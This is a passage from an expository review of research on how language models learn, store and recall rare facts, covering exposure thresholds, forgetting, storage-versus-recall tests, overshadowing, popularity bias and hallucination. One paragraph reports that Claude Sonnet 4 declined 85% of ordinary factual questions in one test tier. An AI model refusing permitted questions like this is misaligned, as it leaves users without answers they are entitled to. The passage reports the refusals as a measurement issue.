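Some experiments suggest that far fewer than 3,000 exposures are enough. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained a model with about 42 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text that included biographies of 20,000 invented people. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. The model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, but its recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures.

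The two results are easier to reconcile if we compare frequencies instead of counts. Ten mentions in a billion tokens is one per 100 million tokens. In the long training run by Gu and colleagues, 3,000 mentions in 512 billion tokens is about one per 170 million. So even the facts that appeared only ten times in Lu and Zhang's training run were more frequent than Gu and colleagues' biographies. This comparison is rough because the experiments also differed in other ways.

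If what matters is a fact's share of the training text, a developer can make a model lose the fact just by adding text about other things. Larger models would also help less than they first appear to, because developers usually train them on more text. If a model and its training text both grow tenfold, the share a fact needs falls about 14-fold, but the number of mentions it needs falls only from, say, 100 to 70.

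A minimum count can still matter when training is short. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) proves that, for a simplified learner, having to see each pattern m times instead of once delays learning by a constant factor but does not change the rate at which more data reduces the loss.

The line between known and unknown facts is not always sharp. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, recall rose gradually as the number of exposures increased tenfold. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) accordingly measures how recall changes with the number of exposures, without looking for a single threshold.

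Training with lower-precision arithmetic can raise the number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact. Lu and Zhang repeated their runs while simulating arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, which newer chips can process faster than the usual 16-bit numbers. On web text, the model needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, yet its loss on new web text was only 2% higher. A developer who tracked only the loss would see little sign that the model was learning fewer rare facts.

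### Forgetting between sightings

The knapsack argument describes what a model should know by the end of training, but the model can also lose rare knowledge along the way. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) argues that small models learn a little from each rare example, then lose it before the next one appears because updates from common text change the same weights.

Researchers trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on web text and inserted examples of artificial tasks, such as learning an arbitrary ordering of 100 tokens. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. The researchers then delivered the same total number of examples in bursts, up to 100 batches of text apart. Models learned less when the gaps were longer, which is consistent with forgetting between bursts.

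In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that the task needed. In a model with 1 billion parameters, they were almost perpendicular to that direction, so ordinary text did little damage.

This is evidence that forgetting is a second cause, alongside competition for capacity. But the experiment used tasks with a pattern to discover, and isolated facts may behave somewhat differently.

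### Two ways past the threshold

If a set of facts falls just below the threshold, a small rise in their frequency can greatly increase how many of them the model learns. Gu and colleagues tried two ways to raise the frequency without giving the facts a larger share of the training text.

Their simplest method was to throw some facts away at random. With fewer people in the biographies, each remaining person appears more often. These are the results for the 410-million-parameter model at a mixing ratio of 20%:

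| People kept | Recall of facts about those people |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

When the researchers discarded the biographies of 560,000 people, the model knew as many facts as about 287,000 complete biographies contain. With everyone included, it did no better than guessing. Performance on general tasks dropped by about one percentage point compared with a model that saw no biographies.

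This trade-off is easy to accept when the people are invented. Someone working with a real archive of village histories would have to accept that the model could learn nothing about almost half the villages. Choosing which villages to keep at random might at least be fairer than keeping the best-known ones.

The other method, compact knowledge mixing, rewrites facts in fewer words so that they can appear more often in the same amount of text. Gu and colleagues tested it on real Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people. They reduced each biography to a line with the person's name, birth date and occupation, and added these lines to the full texts. When the lines amounted to 10% of the original biographies' length, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many birth dates. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20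 times as many. When they discarded half of the biographies instead, it learned four times as many.

Compact rewriting keeps every person in the data, but someone must choose which details go into the short version. The total space for biographies stayed the same, so the model trained on the full texts fewer times. A detail left out of the short version, such as why a painter moved to a particular town, would therefore appear less often than before. The test covered only birth dates, so it couldn't detect this loss.

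### Scholarly references in 38 models

Outsiders can't plant facts in the training text of a large commercial model, but they can test how accurate it is on subjects of different sizes. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from health and climate change to biometric voter registration. An automated service called SourceVerify checked the title, authors, year and other details of the resulting 8,913 references against online catalogs. Smith co-founded the service, so Smith's co-authors tested its accuracy. In that test, it agreed with human reviewers in 94.4% of ratings and never rated a fabricated reference as real.

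Each reference received a score from 0 to 1 for being both accurate and relevant. For 16 models from four families, all of the dense kind that uses every weight for every token, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic in the scholarly catalog OpenAlex, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality, of which model size alone explains 42% and topic frequency adds 18%. Differences in training account for some of the rest, since models of the same size could differ by as much as 0.23 in quality.

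The formula implies that a model ten times larger can make up for a topic having about 1,600 times fewer works, far more than the 14-fold gain in the biography experiments. But S is only a proxy, because it counts the works on a topic, not how often each appeared in the training text, which Smith and colleagues could not see. Another paper on malaria often adds new facts instead of repeating old ones. The models could also cite any work on a topic, so they could give only famous ones even when the topic was small.

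Citation counts better approximate how often a single work appears in the training text, because each citation is another mention. The median correctly recalled reference had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. The larger model could recall less-cited works, but a fiftyfold increase in size lowered the median only threefold.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the best model in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which had 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that scoring 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although their published coefficients give closer to 33 trillion. Kandpal and colleagues' figure for rare trivia, 10¹⁸ parameters, is about 20,000 times the larger of these. The tasks are different, and both estimates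 extend a curve far beyond any model the researchers tested, so neither is much use as a forecast.

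## Are rare facts missing from the weights or only hard to recall?

When a model wrongly answers a question about a village, its weights may lack the fact, or they may encode it but the model can't recall it from that question. Kandpal and colleagues and the PopQA study counted right and wrong answers, which can't separate these two cases. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that the best models encode almost every fact in their test, even those about little-read subjects, but often can't recall them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* concludes that models miss obscure facts because they are too small to store them.

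### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. According to one article, for example, three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

The researchers tested whether a model had encoded this fact by giving it the article's text up to the bassist's name and letting it continue. They also tried the same text with a question about the bassist in place of the unfinished sentence. They then tested whether the model knew the fact by asking it four questions without the article. Two were differently worded questions about who the bassist was, and two were reverse questions about which band Paterson formed.

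A model answered each question eight times. If g(q) is the share of right answers among those that a grader could mark as right or wrong, then a fact counts as

- encoded if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with the article's text
- known if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without it

The models answered the four questions both with and without thinking, where thinking means writing intermediate text before the answer. The researchers switched thinking off for the encoding test because a model might otherwise work out the answer from other facts.

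They graded more than 4 million answers from 13 models. Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without thinking, failed to recall 26–34% of them. With thinking, they still failed on 11–12%. Size mostly helped with storage. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model did not encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Over the same range, the share that a model encoded but could not recall even with thinking grew to as much as 33%.

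To compare rare and popular facts, Calderon and colleagues ranked the articles by page views. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| | Least-read fifth of articles | Most-read fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model could directly recall about 60% of all the facts from little-read articles. It encoded another 35% but could not recall them directly, and only 5.5% were missing. By this measure, recall failures were about six times as common as storage failures.

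GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article, but 74% when the question reversed it. This difference mostly disappeared when models chose from four possible answers, and most models did slightly better on the reversed questions. Rewording a question had no significant effect.

### How much of the gap comes from the tests

The encoding test is easier to pass than the knowledge test because it requires passing only one of two questions, rather than all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would pass the encoding test 99% of the time but the knowledge test only 66% of the time. It would then seem to store nearly everything but be unable to recall a third of it. In practice, a model that gets one question about a fact right will usually get the others right too, so the real distortion must be smaller.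 GPT-5 failed on 17% of encoded facts even when only the two ordinary questions counted.

The article's text may also supply part of the answer. A typical passage was about 100 words long, and a model that has stored a name only roughly might be able to complete it with that much context. The researchers used another model to select facts that nobody could guess from the passage. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because guessing is easier with a partial memory than with none.

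The researchers also picked facts that models were likely to encode, so that they could measure encoding even in small models. The 95–98% figure is therefore not an estimate for obscure facts in general.

WikiProfile also includes only questions with a single right answer, but local history often has several versions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on rare facts with more than one documented account. The three strongest models could nearly always give one account but often couldn't give them all. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave every account for 5% of the facts on average, and the best model with more than a trillion parameters gave every account for 52%. These results don't show whether the models had stored the missing accounts.

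### Questions that the largest models fail

For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li asked 201 models 1,400 short questions, then removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions. Many questions ask when a university, bridge or town was founded. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and one of their papers, systems, employers or co-authors.

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers by trying them on six models of increasing strength. Each question went into the tier of the weakest model that answered it correctly, and questions that all six got wrong went into tier 7. Li discarded a question if a weaker model got it right and a stronger one got it wrong. The last column of the table shows how much scores rose with model size across 93 open models.

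| Tier | Weakest of the six models to answer correctly | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 points |
| 7 | None | 2.2 points |

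Averaged over the tiers, a model ten times larger scored 15.9 points higher. Size alone explained 91% of the variation in overall scores.

On tier 6, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 20.3% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 16.5%. On tier 7, the median model scored about 8% and the best between 22% and 28%. Li thinks some of the right answers on tier 7 were lucky guesses, and about nine of its questions were too easy for that tier.

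These low scores are partly a result of how the questions were chosen. Tier 7 consists of questions a leading model had already failed, so other models were bound to find it hard. The tiers show which models can answer questions that others can't, but they don't measure how much of the world's obscure knowledge a model lacks.

Refusals also lower the scores because they earn no credit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 15% of tier 5 questions and scored 72.6% overall. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85% of them and scored 51.1%. The newer model seems unlikely to have lost that much knowledge, so Li treats the scores of models that often refuse as lower limits on their knowledge.

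The scoring rules also had a large effect on the results. The first version of the study, from April 2026, subtracted points for wrong answers and reported near-zero scores on tier 7 for every model. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), Sturb and LawrenceC found that the scoring did not match its description and that the estimates for leading models depended heavily on the penalty. Li then removed the penalty, and the near-zero scores disappeared.

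In the revised study, newer models scored almost no better than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores rose by 0.13 points a month after Li accounted for size, which is too little to distinguish from zero. By contrast, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

If newer training methods had made stored facts much easier to recall, newer models should have scored higher than older ones of the same size. They didn't, which suggests that storage sets the limit for many of these questions. This evidence isn't conclusive, because more frequent refusals in newer models could hide some improvement.

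### Two kinds of rare fact

The two studies mean different things by "rare". The facts in even a little-read Wikipedia article are well documented compared with most obscure facts. Many websites copy Wikipedia, and developers are likely to prioritize it when they choose training text. WikiProfile takes its facts from the articles' opening paragraphs, which other sites are probably most likely to repeat. A model may therefore have trained many times on facts from articles that few people read.

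A computer scientist with few citations may appear only in the author lists of a few papers and in other people's bibliographies. On average, Li's models recognized 7% of researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with at least 10,000. Citation counts explained only about a third of the variation. Researchers known for a widely used piece of software were recognized much more often than their citation counts would suggest, presumably because tutorials and documentation repeat their names.

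Some facts about well-known subjects are also obscure. Li found that models did much worse on towns' founding years than the towns' prominence would predict. The year often appears only in the history section of a town's Wikipedia page, while most other pages that mention the town are about its weather, sports or trains. For well-known subjects of all kinds, models could supply a name 73% of the time but a founding year only 47% of the time.

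The results are therefore compatible. Large models probably encode most of the facts in Wikipedia's opening paragraphs, and much of their difficulty with those facts is in recalling them. Among rarer facts, a larger share is probably missing from the weights. These include most village histories, except those summarized at the start of an encyclopedia article.

But Li's test can't confirm this, because it only asks direct questions. A model might fail to recognize an obscure researcher's name but still complete a sentence from the acknowledgments of one of their papers. Models recognized researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as those with distinctive names (23% against 45%) after Li controlled for citations. The weights may hold facts about some of these researchers, but in a form that makes them hard to tell apart from others with similar names. Applying Calderon and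 colleagues' encoding test to Li's hardest questions would help show how many facts are absent from the weights.

### What thinking recovers

Thinking offers an indirect check, because it should help more with facts that the weights encode than with facts that they don't. In WikiProfile, models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they didn't encode.

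In Li's study, thinking added 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models and improved the score in 18 of them. It helped most on tiers 3 and 4 and not at all on tier 7, as we would expect if many tier 7 facts were missing from the weights. The average gain was small partly because some models refused more often when thinking.

On Tier 6, thinking raised DeepSeek V4-Pro's score from 16.5% to 46.4%, a gain equal to 36% of the questions it had missed. GPT-5.5's score rose from 67.4% to 69.5%, a gain equal to only 6% of the questions it had missed. Judging by the WikiProfile rates, DeepSeek's model had probably stored many of the answers it failed to give without thinking, while most of the answers GPT-5.5 missed may not have been in its weights. This comparison is rough because thinking can also change how often a model guesses.

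In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) altered what Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote before its answer and found two reasons why thinking helps even with questions that need no reasoning.

The extra computation helps even when the text is meaningless filler. The researchers replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Longer filler helped only up to a point, and no amount of it matched real thinking when the model had many attempts.

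Recalling related facts can also help the model retrieve an answer. With thinking switched off, the model gave the wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. When it could think first, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers then removed the statement that identified the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list, with thinking switched off again. It still answered correctly. When given meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

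The model may invent the related facts, and its final answers were less accurate when it did. On the first set of questions, final answers were right 41% of the time when all the facts in the thinking were true and 26% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Hard questions lead to more mistakes in both the facts and the final answers, which explains part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

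This could be another reason why thinking does little to help models recall the most obscure facts. A model can list the kings of Nepal because many texts list them, but its weights may hold no other facts about a village that would lead it to the name of the village's first teacher.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't do their best thinking by default when recalling facts. Training them with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved their recall.

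### Answers that models recognize but do not give

Some evidence of unrecalled knowledge comes from inside the models. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They collected 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct answer if it had not come up. They then gave every answer a score and measured knowledge as

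K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

Gekhman and colleagues calculated K with scores from the model's outputs, such as the probability of producing each answer, and again with scores from its internal activity. For the internal scores, they trained a simple classifier on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. K was 40% higher on average with the internal scores, but the gap varied by model, from 57% for Gemma 2 to 14% for Llama 3. They call this difference "hidden knowledge".

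For example, one question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called B58. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The model's own probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of them, and the classifier did so in all eight.

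In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Some of these cases could be luck, particularly when there were few different wrong answers. Choosing answers with the classifier raised accuracy from 21% to 24%, and accuracy would have reached 32% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. Asking a model repeatedly is therefore not enough to bring out everything it can recognize.

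Recognizing an answer also takes less information than producing it. A model that holds 5 of the 10 bits needed to identify the small-town mayor of 1923 can narrow the surname to about 32 candidates, so it would name the mayor correctly about 3% of the time. But if it had to choose between the right surname and three others picked at random, it would succeed about 95% of the time, because the other surnames would seldom fit the 5 bits it holds.

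Partial storage like this could explain some of the success on multiple-choice questions, and perhaps some of the facts that models could complete in WikiProfile but not recall.

A hint can also supply information that the weights lack. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. But someone who learns that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without having known it.

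To control for such guesses, the researchers compared the correct first token with the first token of a wrong answer of the same type, choosing pairs to which the model assigned about equal probability. The four models they tested continued more confidently from the correct token in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is evidence of real but fairly weak knowledge. Without the hint, the models seldom found the correct first token, because they were usually more confident in their own wrong one.

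### Traces of forgotten facts

Facts that a model has learned and then forgotten may also leave a trace. For *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 20 invented facts one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After teaching the model the last fact, they asked it about the first 19.

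A model taught every fact by repeating the same statement answered only 1% of these questions correctly. A model taught with 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, answered 46% correctly. In a separate experiment, accuracy on an earlier fact depended almost entirely on how the later facts were taught. It was 8–9% when the later facts were taught with repeated statements and 44–48% when they were taught with varied examples, regardless of how the earlier fact had been taught.

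The researchers then looked at 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. They measured how much training on the fact had raised the log-probability of a sentence stating it, and found that a median of 69% of that increase remained at the end. For example, a sentence that training had made 1,000 times more probable would still be about 120 times more probable than before. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later, so newer facts may have interfered with the recall of older ones that the weights still partly held.

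O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the forgotten facts could be recovered, and the probability of a single sentence is only indirect evidence of whether the model still stores them. The repeated training may also have damaged the model more broadly. Even with varied examples, its average score on a small set of general tests fell from 81% to 62%. Most of the invented facts also contradicted common knowledge, so facts that rarely do, such as the history of a real village, might be forgotten differently.

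## What does a model say when it lacks the detail?

Suppose 95 of the 100 villages in a district celebrate the harvest the same way, and each of the other five has a different custom. A model that has stored only the district's usual custom will describe that custom whichever village a user asks about. It will be right about 95 villages and wrong about the same five every time.

When models lack a particular detail, they tend to give the usual answer for cases of the same kind, known as the majority prior. A visitor to one of the five villages would have little reason to doubt this answer, because it is specific, plausible and true of the neighboring villages.

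Storing the exceptions takes extra capacity, as it did for the villages with unusual market days. Identifying the five exceptions takes about 26 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the 75,287,520 ways to choose five villages out of 100. If each of the five follows one of 16 other customs, recording which one takes another 4 bits per village, or 20 bits for all five.

A model that has learned how common form A is, but not where the exceptions are, gives form A a probability of 0.95 for every village. During pretraining, the loss is then 0.07 bits on a sentence about one of the 95 villages that use form A, and at least 4.3 bits on a sentence about one of the five exceptions. That extra loss pushes the model to learn the exceptions, but only if they come up often enough.

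The way a model picks its words also affects how often it is right. If it drew answers at random according to their probabilities, it would name some other custom 5% of the time, usually for the wrong village, and be right about 90% of the time. If it always gave the most probable answer, it would be right 95% of the time but would never name the other customs.

### Overshadowing

Models can give the usual answer even when the exception was in their training text. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. Another model, Qwen, named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, when asked about a very famous African researcher in machine learning. Each answer fits the question except for one word, "singer" in the first and "African" in the second.

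They call this overshadowing and define it for two groups of training statements that share most of their wording. The common group has m statements, which pair the shared words and a distinguishing phrase a with answer A. The rarer group has n statements, which pair the same shared words and a different phrase b with answer B. Overshadowing occurs when a question contains b but the model still answers A. Its rate is

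R = P(answer A | question with b) / P(answer A | question with a)

The denominator allows for how well the model learned the common statements in the first place.

To measure R under controlled conditions, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on random sequences of tokens. They varied three quantities:

- P = m/n, the relative popularity of the common group, from 2 to 100
- L, the length of the whole question divided by the length of its distinguishing phrase, from 1 to 100
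- S, the number of parameters, from 160 million to 13 billion

R rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of each of the three variables. For popularity, the law is R(P) = α log(P/P_c), where α and P_c are fitted constants. The other two laws have the same form. Going from a ratio of 2:1 to 10:1 therefore raises R as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. A question about a village tends to have a high L, because the village's name may be the only part that differs from a question about any other village.

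The researchers then used these lines to predict how often models would make the same mistake after learning invented facts in ordinary English. The predictions were off by 8% on average. The straight lines must eventually flatten, though. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured rates of 100% for two models at a ratio of 100:1 in an earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*.

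Lack of space can't explain these results, at least in the bigger models. The training set had at most about 20 million tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store it more than 40 times over.

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell overshadowing from missing text. For the 2024 paper, the researchers asked an Olmo model for outstanding female AI scientists, and its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They found 431 mentions of the male version of the phrase in the model's training text and none of the female version, so the model may have learned very little that overshadowing could suppress.

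Zhang and colleagues also developed a method called CoDA that reduces overshadowing without further training. It masks words in the question and checks how the model's predictions change. If masking "African" makes little difference, the model was ignoring that word. CoDA then favors answers that the word makes more probable. Suppose Bengio has a probability of 50% with the word and 60% without it, while a Kenyan researcher has 5% with it and 1% without. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.83 for Bengio and 5 for the Kenyan researcher, so CoDA picks the Kenyan researcher.

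On the researchers' own test, CoDA raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 21.6% to 49.5%. On questions where a supplied passage contradicted what the model had learned, it raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 8.5% to 26.8%. These gains are large, but both models still got more than half the questions wrong, and the researchers tested only these two fairly small models. CoDA considers only answers that are already somewhat probable under the model, so it can't supply a custom that isn't stored in the weights.

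### Do larger models overshadow more?

According to Zhang and colleagues, larger models overshadow more because they compress more efficiently and so merge rare statements into common ones. This seems to conflict with the finding by Gu and colleagues that larger models learn rarer facts. The 2024 paper gives the rates for each model on random sequences, in percent:

| Model | Parameters | Rate at 10:1 | Rate at 100:1 | Average over four ratios |
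|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 57.4 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 72.5 | 99.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 76.6 | 98.3 | 88.8 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 78.5 | 100.0 | 90.3 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 74.3 | 100.0 | 90.6 |

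Within the Pythia family, the average hardly changes until the largest model, and a 17-fold increase in size adds only 5 points. At a ratio of 100:1, the smallest Pythia model overshadowed slightly more than the largest. Phi-2 is the same size as the largest Pythia model but scores almost 7 points higher. Most of the apparent effect of size therefore comes from comparing different families, which also differ in design.

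Even if the effect is real, it can coexist with better recall, because R measures only one kind of mistake. If two models were asked about 100 villages whose customs differ from the usual one, the small model might give the right custom 5 times, the usual custom 60 times and nonsense 35 times. The large model might give the right custom 25 times, the usual custom 70 times and nonsense 5 times. The large model would overshadow more often but also recall five times as many exceptions.

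Something like this seems plausible for real models, since a larger model should learn both the rule and more of the exceptions. It would then make fewer errors, but the remaining ones would be harder to spot. Nobody has shown this on ordinary training text, where rare facts also compete for capacity.

### Choosing the famous answer

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested whether models are more likely to choose a wrong answer when it is famous. They took 12,210 questions from existing collections, had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each, and measured the popularity of every answer by its Wikipedia page views. They built multiple-choice versions of each question that differed only in the wrong options. In one example, the right answer was Marie de' Medici, but the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the more famous Marguerite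 of Valois.

The researchers report that when all three wrong options were more popular than the right one, 99.8% of errors on questions that models could otherwise answer went to a more popular option. That follows almost entirely from the design, since there was no less popular option to choose. A better test is whether models do worse when the wrong options are famous than when they are obscure. These are the accuracies on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts:

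| Model | Wrong options more popular than the right one | Wrong options less popular |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Famous wrong options did not lower the four open models' scores, perhaps because some of those options were easy to rule out. The two commercial models lost about 9 points. The test may not have contrasted famous and less popular options strongly enough, because the researchers used random wrong options whenever they couldn't find three that were less popular than the right answer. The commercial model Claude reportedly chose one of the two most popular options 50.5% of the time while getting 58.7% right. Those figures can't both be correct, because the right answer was always the least popular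 of the four.

The errors are better evidence that models favor famous answers. If a model chose at random among the three famous wrong options, two thirds of its errors would be one of the two most popular. For the five open models with published figures, the share was 94–96%. Popular options also tended to be more plausible, but the link was weak.

In another version, the correct option was "None of the above". Models chose it 11% of the time on average, less than half the rate expected from random guessing, and chose the most popular name 34% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 3% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 69% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

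### Shared mistakes about writing systems

If models fill gaps with whatever is usual, different models should make the same mistakes. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether people write it from right to left. Each model got between 74.5% and 81.5% of the answers right, judged against a database Fukui compiled earlier.

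All four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions. With those accuracies, we would expect about five shared errors if their mistakes were unrelated. A higher number isn't surprising, since some questions are harder for every model, but the models also erred mostly in one direction. They attributed a feature to a script that lacks it in 137 cases and missed a feature that the script has in 35.

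Of the 137, 75 concern whether people use the script for religion. The models answered yes for Thaana, the script of the Maldives, and for Manchu and traditional Mongolian. Fukui's database codes all three as no, on the grounds that none is primarily religious. But the question didn't include the word "primarily", and Buddhist scriptures exist in both Manchu and Mongolian. Fukui acknowledges that historians could reasonably code this feature differently.

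Without the religion question, the models wrongly added 62 features and missed 35, which Fukui finds is significantly different from an even split. An even split may be the wrong comparison, though, because if most scripts lack most of the features, the models have more chances to add a feature wrongly than to miss one. Some of the remaining errors are also debatable. For example, saying that Egyptian hieratic and demotic run from right to left counts as an error in the database, although reference works usually describe them that way.

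Fukui attributes the results to web text, which contains many descriptions of the sacred role of well-known scripts such as Hebrew and Arabic but few of the everyday use of lesser-known ones. A model asked about an unfamiliar script then applies the description of a familiar one. This explanation fits the results, but a general tendency to answer yes would fit them too. Having specialists recode the disputed features and asking each question in a negative form would help separate the two explanations.

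### Is the usual answer the most frequent one?

The village example assumes that the majority prior is whatever is most common. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models 96 questions such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Most models answered each question eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80% of the total. When the models could pick any word, 46% of their answers were "serendipity".

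The models' usual answer was the most frequent word in general text in only 14 of the 96 categories. When naming a vegetable, models said "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato", which is about three times as common a word, only 4 times in 828 answers. "Serendipity" was one of the rarest of the 122 words that models picked. If a model had drawn from the observed answers in proportion to word frequency, it would have given the usual answer 12% of the time on average, but models actually gave it 63% of the time.

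Raw frequency is therefore a poor guide to the majority prior, although it has some influence. Within a category, more frequent words tended to get more answers (an average rank correlation of 0.30). How often people give something as an example of its category might be a better guide. Potatoes, for instance, appear in many recipes that never call them vegetables. Parikh did not count such examples, so this is a guess.

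People also favor typical examples, but much less strongly. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with earlier records of American students' first answers. The most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of students named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of students, but models gave it in 3 of 828 answers.

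Part of this narrowing happens after pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 gave the census's usual answer 23% of the time before post-training and 54% after supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains it on example conversations. Later stages changed the rate little. Some of the increase comes from learning to answer questions at all. The model already favored the usual answer before post-training, ranking it first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

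These models certainly know the word "orange", so the census measures what they say by default, not what they say when they lack knowledge. Models' opinions show similar uniformity. But the result still changes what we should expect for the 100 villages. If travel writers mostly describe one of the five unusual harvests, a model might treat that custom as typical of the district and be wrong about nearly all the other villages.

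### Why models guess

A model that lacks a fact could say so instead of guessing. Guo and Li's theorem on membership testing gives one reason why limited memory can leave a model confident in false claims. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two more reasons for such confidence, one from pretraining and one from how developers score models afterwards. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

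For pretraining, they compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Imagine a pile of statements in which half are true and half are random errors. We sort them with a language model by accepting each statement whose probability is above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

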